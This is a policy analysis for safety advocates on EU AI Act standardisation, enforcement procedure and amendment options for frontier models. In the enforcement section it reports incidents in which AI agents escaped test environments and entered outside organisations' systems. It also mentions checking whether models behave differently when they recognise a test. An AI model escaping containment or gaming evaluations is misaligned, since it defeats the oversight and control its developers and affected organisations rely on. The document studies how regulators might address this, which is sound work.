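A harmonised standard for frontier models could one day replace the Code of Practice as the text that compliance staff work from. Companies would build its tests into their release procedures because following it would give them legal protection that the Code can't. Once the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal, removing it would take a formal procedure. An advocate who got one good testing requirement into such a standard might therefore influence every major developer for years.

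But the Commission hasn't requested such a standard, so for now advocates can only prepare.

### What the presumption of conformity does

Article 40 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*) makes the presumption of conformity available for GPAI models and for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. For GPAI models, it can extend to the duties of both tiers, but only "to the extent that those standards cover" them. For example, a company that followed only a cybersecurity standard would get no protection for its biological testing. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements.

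The presumption of conformity shifts the burden of evidence but leaves the duty itself in place, according to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026). A provider that relies on its own methods must convince the AI Office that they satisfy Article 55. If it followed a cited standard instead, the authorities would have to disprove conformity, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ on standards.

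Suppose a standard prescribed a test of whether a model helps novices produce a pathogen, and a company's model passed after the test was run correctly. The AI Office could still find a breach, but it would need evidence that the test had missed a real danger. Gathering that evidence could take a small evaluation unit months of laboratory work. A weak standard could therefore do more harm than a weak code, because it would protect companies that did only what it required.

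The Code gives no such protection because it didn't go through the standards bodies, so its signatories must still show that what they did was enough.

### From request to citation

The process has six steps, which Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, describe in an explainer last updated in July 2025.

1. **Request.** The Commission drafts a request in consultation with the standards bodies and other stakeholders. It specifies which legal provisions the standards must cover and by when. Representatives of the member states must approve it.
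2. **Acceptance.** The request for high-risk systems went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. They may refuse a request but usually accept, even when they doubt that they can meet the deadline.
3. **Drafting.** Experts write the text in JTC 21, the joint AI committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. More than 1,000 experts contribute across five working groups, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). A draft needs their consensus to move on.
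4. **Enquiry.** The national bodies collect comments on the complete draft and vote on it. The working group decides which comments to accept. It may also delete a passage that has proved too controversial, which can leave part of the request unanswered.
5. **Formal vote.** The national bodies accept or reject the revised text. A country that votes yes can propose only minor edits, while a rejection can lead to another round of drafting. CEN and CENELEC publish a standard that passes.
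6. **Assessment and citation.** The Commission checks the standard against the request and the Act. If it approves, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and only then does the presumption apply.

The Commission has some influence during drafting. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers and advise on what the law requires. But the Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it is not allowed to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text meets the legal requirements and the drafters followed the procedure.

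The Commission plans to have its own staff do the final assessment, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Two of the criteria would matter a great deal for frontier models. The first is that tests should be reproducible and give an objectively verifiable result, which is difficult if the result depends on how skilfully testers draw out a model's abilities. The second is that requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. Much of the Code would fit the second badly, including its rules on risk managers and the qualifications of outside evaluators. It is unclear how strictly the Commission would apply this criterion, since the only AI Act standard published by October 2026 is itself about how companies organise themselves.

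A standard is hard to overturn once it has been cited. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object if it thinks the standard doesn't meet the Act's requirements, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. An advocacy group can't object itself, so it would have to persuade a government or Parliament with evidence that the standard falls short. Companies would presumably keep the presumption of conformity while the Commission considered the objection.

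### The record on high-risk systems

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards for high-risk systems in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards were due by 30 April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and set a new deadline of 31 August, which they also missed.

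The drafts were late, and when about a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025, they also found faults with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a possible shortcut. Officials concluded that its concept of risk and its overall purpose differed too much from those of the Act.

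In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, aimed at making the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Anyone who had waited until then to join would have missed the chance to write those drafts.

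CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, on quality management systems, on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026) and published it in October. It was the only one completed by then, and the European Parliament's researchers reported that the rest were still in development. The Commission does not appear to have cited the standard by early December, so companies can't yet claim the presumption of conformity. The delays also contributed to the postponement of the high-risk rules.

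Much of the delay was foreseeable. JTC 21 is unusually large, and Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, notes that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no state of the art. Harmonised standards also came late under EU laws on medical devices and radio equipment.

### The missing request

The Commission appears to have deliberately held off requesting standards for GPAI models. *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the Commission wanted to see how the Code worked before starting on standards, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. The European Parliament's researchers confirmed in October 2026 that the Commission had still not requested them, and it appears not to have done so by early December.

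Publishing a GPAI standard by 2030 looks realistic. The first standard for high-risk systems took 41 months from request to publication. At the same pace, if the Commission requested a GPAI standard in January 2027, the first text would appear in June 2030, before the Commission's assessment.

Article 40 gives advocates only a modest legal argument for an earlier start. It requires the Commission to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay" for the high-risk requirements, but for the GPAI duties only "as applicable". The Commission can plausibly reply that it needs experience with the Code first.

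A change would probably first appear publicly in the European Commission's annual standardisation programme. The 2026 edition puts AI first among its five priorities, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC Welcome the European Commission’s Annual Union Work Programme 2026* (2026), but no GPAI request had followed by October. Advocates should check the next edition as soon as it appears, because consultation on a request may already be under way.

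### What advocates can do before a request exists

#### Propose wording for the request

The wording of the request matters because the Commission will judge the finished standard against it. If the request calls only for a standard on model evaluation, the committee could deliver a paperwork checklist and officials would have little ground to refuse it. If the request also specifies what the tests must establish, officials can send back a standard that omits those requirements.

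A useful draft would set minimum results and leave the methods to the experts, for example:

| Subject | Vague request | More useful request |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Methods for evaluating models | A way to compare what novices can do with the model and with older tools |
| Testers' effort | Appropriate testing | A minimum effort to draw out dangerous abilities, with records that others can check |
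| Security | Protection of model weights | Named types of attacker that the protection must withstand |
| Updates | A review after several years | Test methods in a separate document that the committee reviews every year |

Article 40 requires the Commission to consult the AI Board and relevant stakeholders, including the Advisory Forum, when it prepares a standardisation request. The Board has a subgroup on standardisation, and member state officials sit on the committee that approves requests. These people are better to approach than JTC 21, which has to keep to what the Commission requests if it wants its work cited. A group could write two pages of proposed wording within a few weeks and send them to all of these bodies.

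#### Join a national standards body

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. Each body's committees decide the country's comments and votes, and can appoint experts to the European working groups. A member organisation can therefore try to influence the text both while experts draft it and when countries vote on it.

Joining JTC 21 early has advantages even though it isn't working on a GPAI standard. New members need time to learn the procedure and become known, and the drafting group of October 2025 shows that a committee in a hurry turns to the people it already has. The current drafts on risk management and cybersecurity may also become models for a later GPAI standard. But experts can't act purely as campaigners, because the code of conduct requires them to work "for the net benefit of the European community", even against the wishes of whoever pays them.

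#### Contribute to international standards

European committees try to build on the work of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, Europe can adopt an international standard in full. Advocates could therefore start developing a standard for frontier-model testing at ISO and IEC before the Commission requests one, then offer JTC 21 the finished text.

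There is plenty of room for such work. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) reviews standards on robustness, meaning how reliably a system performs under changed or hostile conditions, and finds that they largely omit generative and general-purpose models. But the rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that an international text will be of little use in Europe if it treats risk mainly as a threat to the company's own objectives, so its drafters should start from the Act's definition of systemic risk. They would also need agreement from countries that have no interest in making EU law work.

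### What taking part costs

CEN and CENELEC don't pay experts for their time, and normally, experts aren't reimbursed for travel either. National bodies typically charge a participation fee as well, so a group should ask for a quote before committing. For most groups, staff time will be the largest cost. If one specialist spent a day a week on a standard that took 41 months, the group would have paid for about eight months of full-time work, and the Commission could still decline to cite the standard.

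Some public money is available. The EU-backed programme StandICT has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts, mainly for work in international standards bodies. That averages a little under €8,000 each, which would pay for travel and a few weeks of work but not a salaried position. The Commission says the programme's next funding call will focus on AI and harmonised standards.

The EU also funds four organisations to represent interests that might otherwise be missing. They can take part at European level without first joining a national committee, and the Commission consults them before it submits a request.

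| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year, for all its standards work | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Chairs the working group on risk and quality management |

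None of the four specialises in biological weapons or loss of control over AI. But ANEC already has representatives in the relevant meetings, and a safety group could offer it technical advice and draft text at far lower cost than sending its own expert to every meeting. The group's argument would have to fit ANEC's mandate, for instance by showing how unsafe models could harm consumers. The cheapest way to follow the committee is ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which ETUC's task group helps to produce.

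Outsiders can see very little of the drafting. Experts aren't allowed to reveal working drafts or discussions, and JTC 21 does not publish its agendas, minutes or list of members. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but by then the draft is complete. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy. In November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the Commission but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Her suggestions aren't binding, so advocates can't count on seeing working drafts unless they join.

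### Common specifications as a fallback

If standards don't arrive or aren't good enough, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, and adopt them by implementing act. Like harmonised standards, these give a presumption of conformity. A provider that chose another method would have to show that it was at least equivalent. Common specifications could be better for advocates than a standard, because advocates would deal with officials and national governments instead of a committee of more than a thousand experts.

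But the Commission can use Article 41 only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. Without a request for a GPAI standard, it cannot use this fallback for frontier models either. Its separate power to impose common rules if the Code proves inadequate does not depend on a request.

The Commission has also been reluctant to use common specifications where it could. In February 2026, after two missed deadlines for high-risk systems, it said it had no plans to develop any and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It has preferred to draft interim guidelines, as CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported. Guidelines are quicker to write but don't give companies a presumption of conformity.

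This could change with the revision of the EU's general law on standardisation, which the Commission proposed in October 2026. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may use common specifications and cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It would also let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. Frontier-model testing is arguably both, so advocates have a reason to follow the proposal through Parliament and the Council. But four years is still a long time in AI, and CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency.

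### Is evaluation science ready for a standard?

A sceptic could argue that advocates should be glad the Commission is waiting. Standards work best when experts know from long experience which measurements indicate safety. Pouget and colleagues use the example of food, where a standard can set a maximum lead content and a laboratory can check it. They doubt that experts will be able to set similar limits for high-risk AI, because the field is too diverse and too new. Limits for frontier models would be even harder to set, because nobody knows which score on a biology test separates a safe model from a dangerous one, and better prompting can change a model's score.

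A premature standard would also supersede the Code for the duties it covered, even if the Code were better. The AI Office can update the Code much faster than JTC 21 can revise a standard, so a company that wanted lighter duties might prefer a fixed test from 2030 to a Code that officials keep tightening.

If safety advocates wait for the science to mature, others will write the first draft. Committees build on existing texts, comments at the enquiry stage mostly amend what is there, and the formal vote allows only minor edits. If the first draft defines evaluation as a set of multiple-choice questions, a newcomer who wants realistic tests with human novices will have to persuade a whole working group to start again.

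Each argument is right about a different part of a standard. Experts could already agree on how to document a test, record how hard the testers tried, protect model weights and preserve results so that someone else can check them. None of this requires agreeing on how much biological knowledge is too much for a model. The choice of tests and the limits for acceptable results should stay in a text that officials can change within months, which for now means the Code.

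Advocates shouldn't press the Commission for a broad standardisation request on GPAI yet. They would do better to have wording ready for a narrow one and keep a contact in ANEC or a national standards body, which might take a few weeks a year. A specialist working regularly in JTC 21 would be worth paying for only once the Commission started consulting on a request.

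## The case for working through enforcement

To fine a provider for breaching Article 55, the Commission has to explain what the article requires. Its guidelines can stay general, but in an enforcement decision it has to judge whether one company's tests, safeguards or security were good enough. Other providers would read the decision closely because they could be fined too. If the company appealed, the Court of Justice could interpret the duty in a way that bound both the Commission and the industry.

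The Commission reportedly plans to open its first two formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027. They raise the question of whether the Act's duties cover a model that a company is still testing. Advocates could influence how the Act applies to every frontier developer by giving officials good evidence and legal arguments before those officials commit to a position. But outsiders have few rights in these cases, and if the Commission loses one, models still in testing could remain outside the duties for years.

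### From an information request to a fine

The AI Office might suspect that a company tests its models in an environment they could break out of. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can then demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may first discuss the matter with the company in a "structured dialogue". A formal request must include its legal basis, purpose and deadline.

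If the company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can also evaluate an upper-tier model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, without having to show that the company's answers were insufficient.

The Commission can then "request" measures, although a company that ignores the request risks a fine. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to add safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider of an upper-tier model promises suitable safeguards during the dialogue, the Commission can make the promise binding and end the matter.

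The Commission's general power to request compliance doesn't cover the upper-tier duties in Article 55, so if a company neglects them, the Commission apparently can't tell it to comply. It has to evaluate the model before it can require safeguards, seek a fine, or take the drastic step of restricting the model. Evaluations take the most technical staff, so the AI Office's size matters more than it first appears.

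The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing an information request. When it sets the amount, the Commission must take into account commitments made under the Code of Practice.

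The enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but models that were on the market before August 2025 have another year, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Frontier companies replace their models so often that this exception should matter little for their flagships.

### How the Commission has to conduct a case

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the rules of procedure. The Commission adopted it on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

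The regulation lets the Commission ask for broad access to models, including the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. The Commission can also ask for everything the company's own employees can use, and it can make the company switch off logging so that it can't watch the tests. An evaluator with this much access could examine a version of the model without safeguards and check whether the model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test.

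The Commission can hire independent experts for an evaluation through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. An organisation that tests models for developers may therefore have to choose between that work and evaluating them for the Commission.

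The Commission formally begins a case that may lead to a fine by opening proceedings, though it can use its other powers before then. It must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company's outside lawyers and experts can see nearly the whole file, while the company itself gets versions with other people's confidential information removed. The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, but the total is normally capped at ten years.

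In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight suggests an infringement. For safety advocates, this may be the most valuable power in the regulation, because a fine comes long after a dangerous release. It may also be the easiest to challenge in court. Articles 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, and a company could argue that the Commission can't give itself such a power in a procedural act.

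### The Omnibus powers cover products

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office a second set of powers, in Articles 75a to 75d. These cover AI systems, meaning the products people use, when the same company or group also developed the underlying GPAI model. They also cover AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Omnibus leaves some areas to national authorities, including critical infrastructure and certain regulated products.

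A chatbot and the model inside it can therefore fall under different powers, even though one company makes both and one office supervises them.

| | GPAI models (Articles 91 to 93 and 101) | AI systems (Articles 75a to 75d) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at stake | Articles 53 to 55, including systemic risk | Rules for AI systems, such as banned practices and transparency |
| Entering premises | No express power | Yes, within the EU, with police help if necessary |
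| Daily penalties | No express power | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Charging the company for the investigation | No express power | Yes, where the company broke the rules |
| Publishing the decision | No express duty | Required for infringements and binding commitments |

For the company with a turnover of €40 billion, the daily penalty could reach about €5.5 million. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for calculating amounts, but it does not expressly authorise the Commission to impose one. The mention looks like a drafting leftover, and a court might not infer that power from it.

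The AI Office can't enter a company's premises under the product rules just to check whether the company complies with Article 55. However, the European Parliament and Council allow the Office to use information from product investigations "only for the purpose of this Regulation", and the duties for models are part of the same regulation. Officials who found evidence about a model during a lawful product inspection could arguably use that evidence to enforce the duties for models.

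### The first cases

On 9 October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the scientific panel that the AI Office had sent its first formal information requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

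Requests like these can change what companies do before anyone finds a breach. A company that has to explain its containment measures in writing, and can be fined for misleading answers, has a reason to check those measures first.

Virkkunen didn't name any companies in the speech, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the same day that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had disclosed over the summer that AI agents had got out of test environments and into outside organisations' systems. The companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

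On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a summary of the report published two days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). When it requested information from both companies in October, the Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

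As of 6 December, the Commission had publicly confirmed only the requests. Reports of the planned investigations come from unnamed sources, and officials could still drop the plans if the replies are convincing.

### Do the duties cover a model in testing?

#### The companies' argument

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act's definitions support a broad reading of that exemption. The definition of a GPAI model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The definition of a provider, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*, also depends on placing a model on the market, so a company could argue that it isn't the provider of a model it never released and has no duties for it.

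According to Constantin, lawyers told reporters in October that the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. A policy argument supports their reading. Companies run dangerous-capability tests to find problems before release, and they might test less or write less down if every failed test could lead to a fine.

#### The Commission's argument

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. The word "development" would be almost redundant if nothing before release counted. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate a model before they first place it on the market. The duty to notify the Commission can also arise before training ends.

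When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed "AI acting outside human control" among the risks the rules address. As a press release, it shows how officials read the Act but has little weight in court. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

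Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent's accidental escape from a simulated environment fits that definition badly, even though the agent has reached the real world if it breaks into another organisation.

#### Three readings and what they mean for internal use

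The two arguments leave room for at least three readings:

| Situation | Duties start at release | Release makes earlier development count | Duties cover all of a provider's frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company tests a model it already sells | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A model escapes during testing and the company releases it a month later | Escape not covered | Covered from release, including how the company dealt with the escape | Covered from the start |
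| A model escapes and the company never releases it | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A company uses a model only for its own work | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |

The middle reading fits the text best because it gives the word "development" a purpose without contradicting the definitions of provider and GPAI model. But it would give a company an incentive to keep its most dangerous model in-house. Someone could still steal that model, it could escape, or the company could use it to build a more capable one.

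Recital 97 implies that the duties could apply to some models used only inside a company. It says the duties shouldn't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights aren't affected. If a company used an unreleased model to run safety checks on its commercial chatbot, for example, officials could argue that the model was essential to the product. That argument would be much harder to make for a model that only helped researchers design experiments. Since a recital can't create a duty that the articles don't contain, the Commission would still need a plausible reading of "placing on the market" that covers internal use.

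The present cases may depend on whether a model was already on sale when it was tested. According to Stan, one of the OpenAI models involved was the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling it in the EU at the time, the tests didn't take place before release, and the exemption would be hard to invoke. OpenAI could reply that the tested version differed from the one it sold. The Commission would then have to decide when two versions count as the same model.

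Companies have another possible defence based on timing. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, when Article 55 applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. A company could argue that the Commission can't punish conduct from before 2 August. The Commission might answer that an inadequate risk assessment remains a breach until the company corrects it. It could also still punish misleading answers to its later requests.

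The Commission could clarify much of this in its guidelines without waiting for a case. It might prefer to, because guidelines can cover internal use in general, while a decision has to stay close to the facts of one incident.

### Will the first cases really settle the duties?

An investigation might not end in a reasoned public decision, which the case for enforcement depends on. If a company offers good enough commitments, the Commission can make them binding without deciding whether the company broke the law. Advocates might then get better containment at two companies while the argument about testing remained open.

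The rules for cases involving AI models don't expressly require the Commission to publish its decisions. The procedural regulation lets the Commission ask which parts of a decision contain business secrets, which suggests it expects to publish them. But companies will press for heavy redactions. Advocates should ask early for a public version that explains the legal reasoning, even if it leaves out technical details. Members of the European Parliament could make the same request.

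Cases are also slow. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. An AI Act case at that pace would end around the beginning of 2029, and an appeal could take years more. By then, the companies would have replaced the models several times. The interpretation would still apply to the newer models, but it would come too late if the greatest danger arises within two or three years.

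The most serious objection is that the Commission could lose in court. A model's escape during internal testing is an attractive first case because the public can easily see why it matters, but the Act's wording also gives companies their best defence in such a case. If the Court held that the duties begin only at release, the Commission couldn't reverse that through guidelines, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

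Advocates should therefore encourage officials to start with the legally safest case. If one of the models was already on the EU market, the Commission could examine whether the company had assessed the risk of loss of control and protected the model properly. It could leave models that companies use only internally until later. This would disappoint anyone who wants a quick ruling on those models, but winning a modest case would be more useful than pursuing a more ambitious one and losing.

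### How outsiders can take part

Outsiders can influence a case in several ways, but only some of them have a right to be heard.

| Route | Who can use it | Is it a legal right? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower report | People who work with or for a provider | Yes: EU law covers the report and protects eligible people |
| Complaint about a GPAI model | Companies or groups that build an AI system on it | Yes, but not a right to an investigation |
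| Complaint about an AI system | Anyone | Yes, but not for Articles 53 to 55 |
| Published evaluation or legal memo | Anyone | No right to a response |
| Parliamentary question | Members of the European Parliament | Yes for members, no for the people who suggest questions |
| Comments on procedural rules | Anyone, while a consultation is open | No right to a particular result |

#### Whistleblowers

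Employees and contractors can know things that no outside test would reveal, such as whether managers ignored a warning before an escape. They can report through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, the only one of the three official channels that accepts anonymous reports, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who sent the report.

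The Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements, but the directive takes effect through member states' national laws. An engineer in California probably can't rely on it against an American employer. Advocates could help potential whistleblowers by paying for independent legal advice and explaining what evidence officials need. One specific report about a company's test records might be more useful than months of outside research, but advocates can't count on getting one.

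#### Downstream complaints

A downstream provider, someone who builds an AI system on a model, has the strongest formal position. It can complain that the model's provider has breached any of Articles 53 to 55. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*, the complaint must describe the relevant facts and name the provisions at stake. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint and later wants to close them, it must first let the complainant express its views, a right the procedural regulation gives to no other outsider.

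Downstream companies, however, depend on the supplier they would be accusing, so a start-up whose product runs on one company's model will hesitate to complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to identify themselves. PPC Land adds that the accused company can get access to the file and that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the file.

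A non-profit that publishes a free research assistant built on a commercial model arguably qualifies to complain as a downstream provider, because the definition of a provider includes those who offer a system free of charge. The Commission asks complainants to explain why they qualify, and a tool built only to complain would look contrived, so a group that already offers a real tool has a much better argument. Groups without one could find a willing company and write the technical part of its complaint.

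#### General complaints

Under Article 85, anyone can complain about an infringement to the relevant market surveillance authority, the body that supervises AI systems. For a frontier company's own products, that is usually the AI Office. The Office's complaint form expressly excludes Articles 53 to 55, so advocates can't use it to report an inadequate biological risk assessment, though they could report a chatbot that manipulates people in a way the Act bans.

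A less obvious route is through national authorities, which can ask the AI Office to investigate the provider of a GPAI model, according to the European Commission's *Recital 162*. An advocate with good contacts in one member state might persuade an authority there to make such a request, which the advocate couldn't make alone.

#### Evidence without a right to be heard

Anyone can send the AI Office a test result, an analysis of a company's incident report or a memo on Article 2(8). A memo is probably the best use of a few weeks for the planned investigations. It should set out which models were on the EU market at the time, what each company's safety framework promised about containment, and how the published facts compare with those promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code's safety chapter, so officials can judge them against their own commitments.

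Anyone who volunteers documents to the European Commission for a case should assume that the accused company's lawyers will read them. Under the Commission's procedural regulation, people who volunteer documents agree that the company may get access to them, subject to the regulation's rules. A group with confidential sources should remove anything that could identify those sources and mark other sensitive passages before it submits a file.

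#### Parliamentary questions and procedural rules

A parliamentary question takes an afternoon to draft and can produce facts that the Commission hasn't published. In June 2026, Virkkunen disclosed how many people work on AI safety at the AI Office in response to a question from Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Advocates could suggest questions about how many evaluations the Office has started or whether it will publish its decisions. The Commission will rarely comment on an open case, so questions about resources and general policy are more likely to get useful answers.

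The consultation on procedure has closed, as Digital Watch reported in *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The law firm CMS noted that the draft already covered source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The final text kept all of these, so any attempt by companies to remove them in the consultation failed. The Commission may still adopt similar rules on access to the file in product cases, but for frontier models, advocates would now do better to influence how officials use the procedure than to seek changes to its text.

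### Should advocates lobby for staff or for rules?

All of this work depends on the 36-person evaluation unit that Stan reported on. Virkkunen told Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole Office. The two figures may come from different dates or ways of counting, but they are similar in size.

With 36 staff, the unit has about three people for each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list. If the two planned investigations each needed five people full-time, they would occupy more than a quarter of the unit. The rest would have to read companies' safety frameworks and reports, follow incidents and prepare evaluations. The Commission can hire outside experts, but its own staff would still have to choose the questions, check the work and defend the result in court.

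The Digital Omnibus now says that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" for enforcement. A recital from the European Parliament and Council also calls for enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise. Neither gives a number or changes the EU's normal budget procedure. Advocates can quote this language at a budget hearing, but they would struggle to win a lawsuit with it.

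Hiring more enforcement staff would probably help more at the moment than adding another rule. The Act already lets the Commission demand a model's weights, but that power is of little use if nobody has time to test the model. Extra evaluators would help enforce nearly every duty, whereas clearer wording on forecasts would improve only that one area. Some companies might even support the request, since a larger office could answer their questions faster. At an assumed €150,000 a year per person, 20 more specialists would cost €3 million a year, a tiny share of the EU budget.

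But an advocacy group has less influence over the budget than this comparison suggests. The Commission, Parliament and national governments negotiate staffing along with hundreds of other requests, and new posts could go to parts of the Office that don't work on severe risks. The Office also has to compete for specialists with the companies it supervises, which can pay far more. Hiring more evaluators also wouldn't fix a legal gap. If the Act doesn't cover models that companies use only internally, even a unit of 200 couldn't fine companies for failing to assess those models.

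The best approach is to make a narrow request for more permanent posts in the AI safety unit and a separate budget for outside evaluations. The negotiations over the EU's next seven-year budget, which begins in 2028, are a better opportunity for this than a general appeal for resources. Advocates could also ask legislators to let the AI Office recover its costs in cases about models, as it already can in cases about products. A company that broke the rules would then pay for the investigation, although the Office would still need enough people to carry it out.

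## The case for preparing for the review of the Act

The Commission can interpret the Act's duties for frontier models and enforce them, but only Parliament and the Council can add new ones. One sentence in an amendment could extend Article 55 to models that a company keeps for its own use, and the change would also bind companies that refused to sign the Code of Practice.

The Act schedules reviews that could lead to such amendments, mostly in 2028 and 2029. Groups that have evidence and usable legal text ready will have an advantage over those that start work when the Commission publishes its report. However, Parliament and the Council amended the law once in 2026 without waiting for those reviews, and many of their changes weakened it.

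### Gaps that only an amendment can close

| Gap | Why other instruments can't close it | Possible amendment |
|---|---|---|
| A model used only inside a company probably escapes the duties | Guidelines can't override the Act's definitions | Start the duties at a fixed point in training, whether or not the company releases the model |
| The provider alone decides whether a model is safe to release | The Code leaves the limit to the provider, which can also leave the Code | Require a waiting period after the AI Office gets the safety report |
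| The Commission apparently can't order a company to comply with Article 55 | Procedural rules can't create a power that the Act lacks | Add Article 55 to the list in Article 93 |
| The Commission can't designate a dangerous model that isn't general-purpose | Guidelines can stretch the term only so far | Allow designation for dangerous capabilities alone |
| Most outsiders can't formally complain about a model | The right to complain comes from the Act | Extend it to Articles 53 to 55 |

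Some of these amendments would be much harder to pass than others. Adding Article 55 to Article 93 looks like correcting an oversight, and a government that opposed it would have to justify letting the Commission fine a company for a breach but not order it to stop. A waiting period would delay every major release in Europe, so companies would fight it. Requiring the AI Office's approval before release would go even further and need far more staff than the Office has.

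### What Article 112 schedules

Article 112, which the Omnibus left unchanged, requires the Commission to review different parts of the Act on different dates. Article 97 also requires a report on the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts.

| Date | Subject | Does it reach GPAI models? |
|---|---|---|
| Every year, until the delegated powers end | The list of high-risk uses and the list of banned practices | No, both lists concern AI systems |
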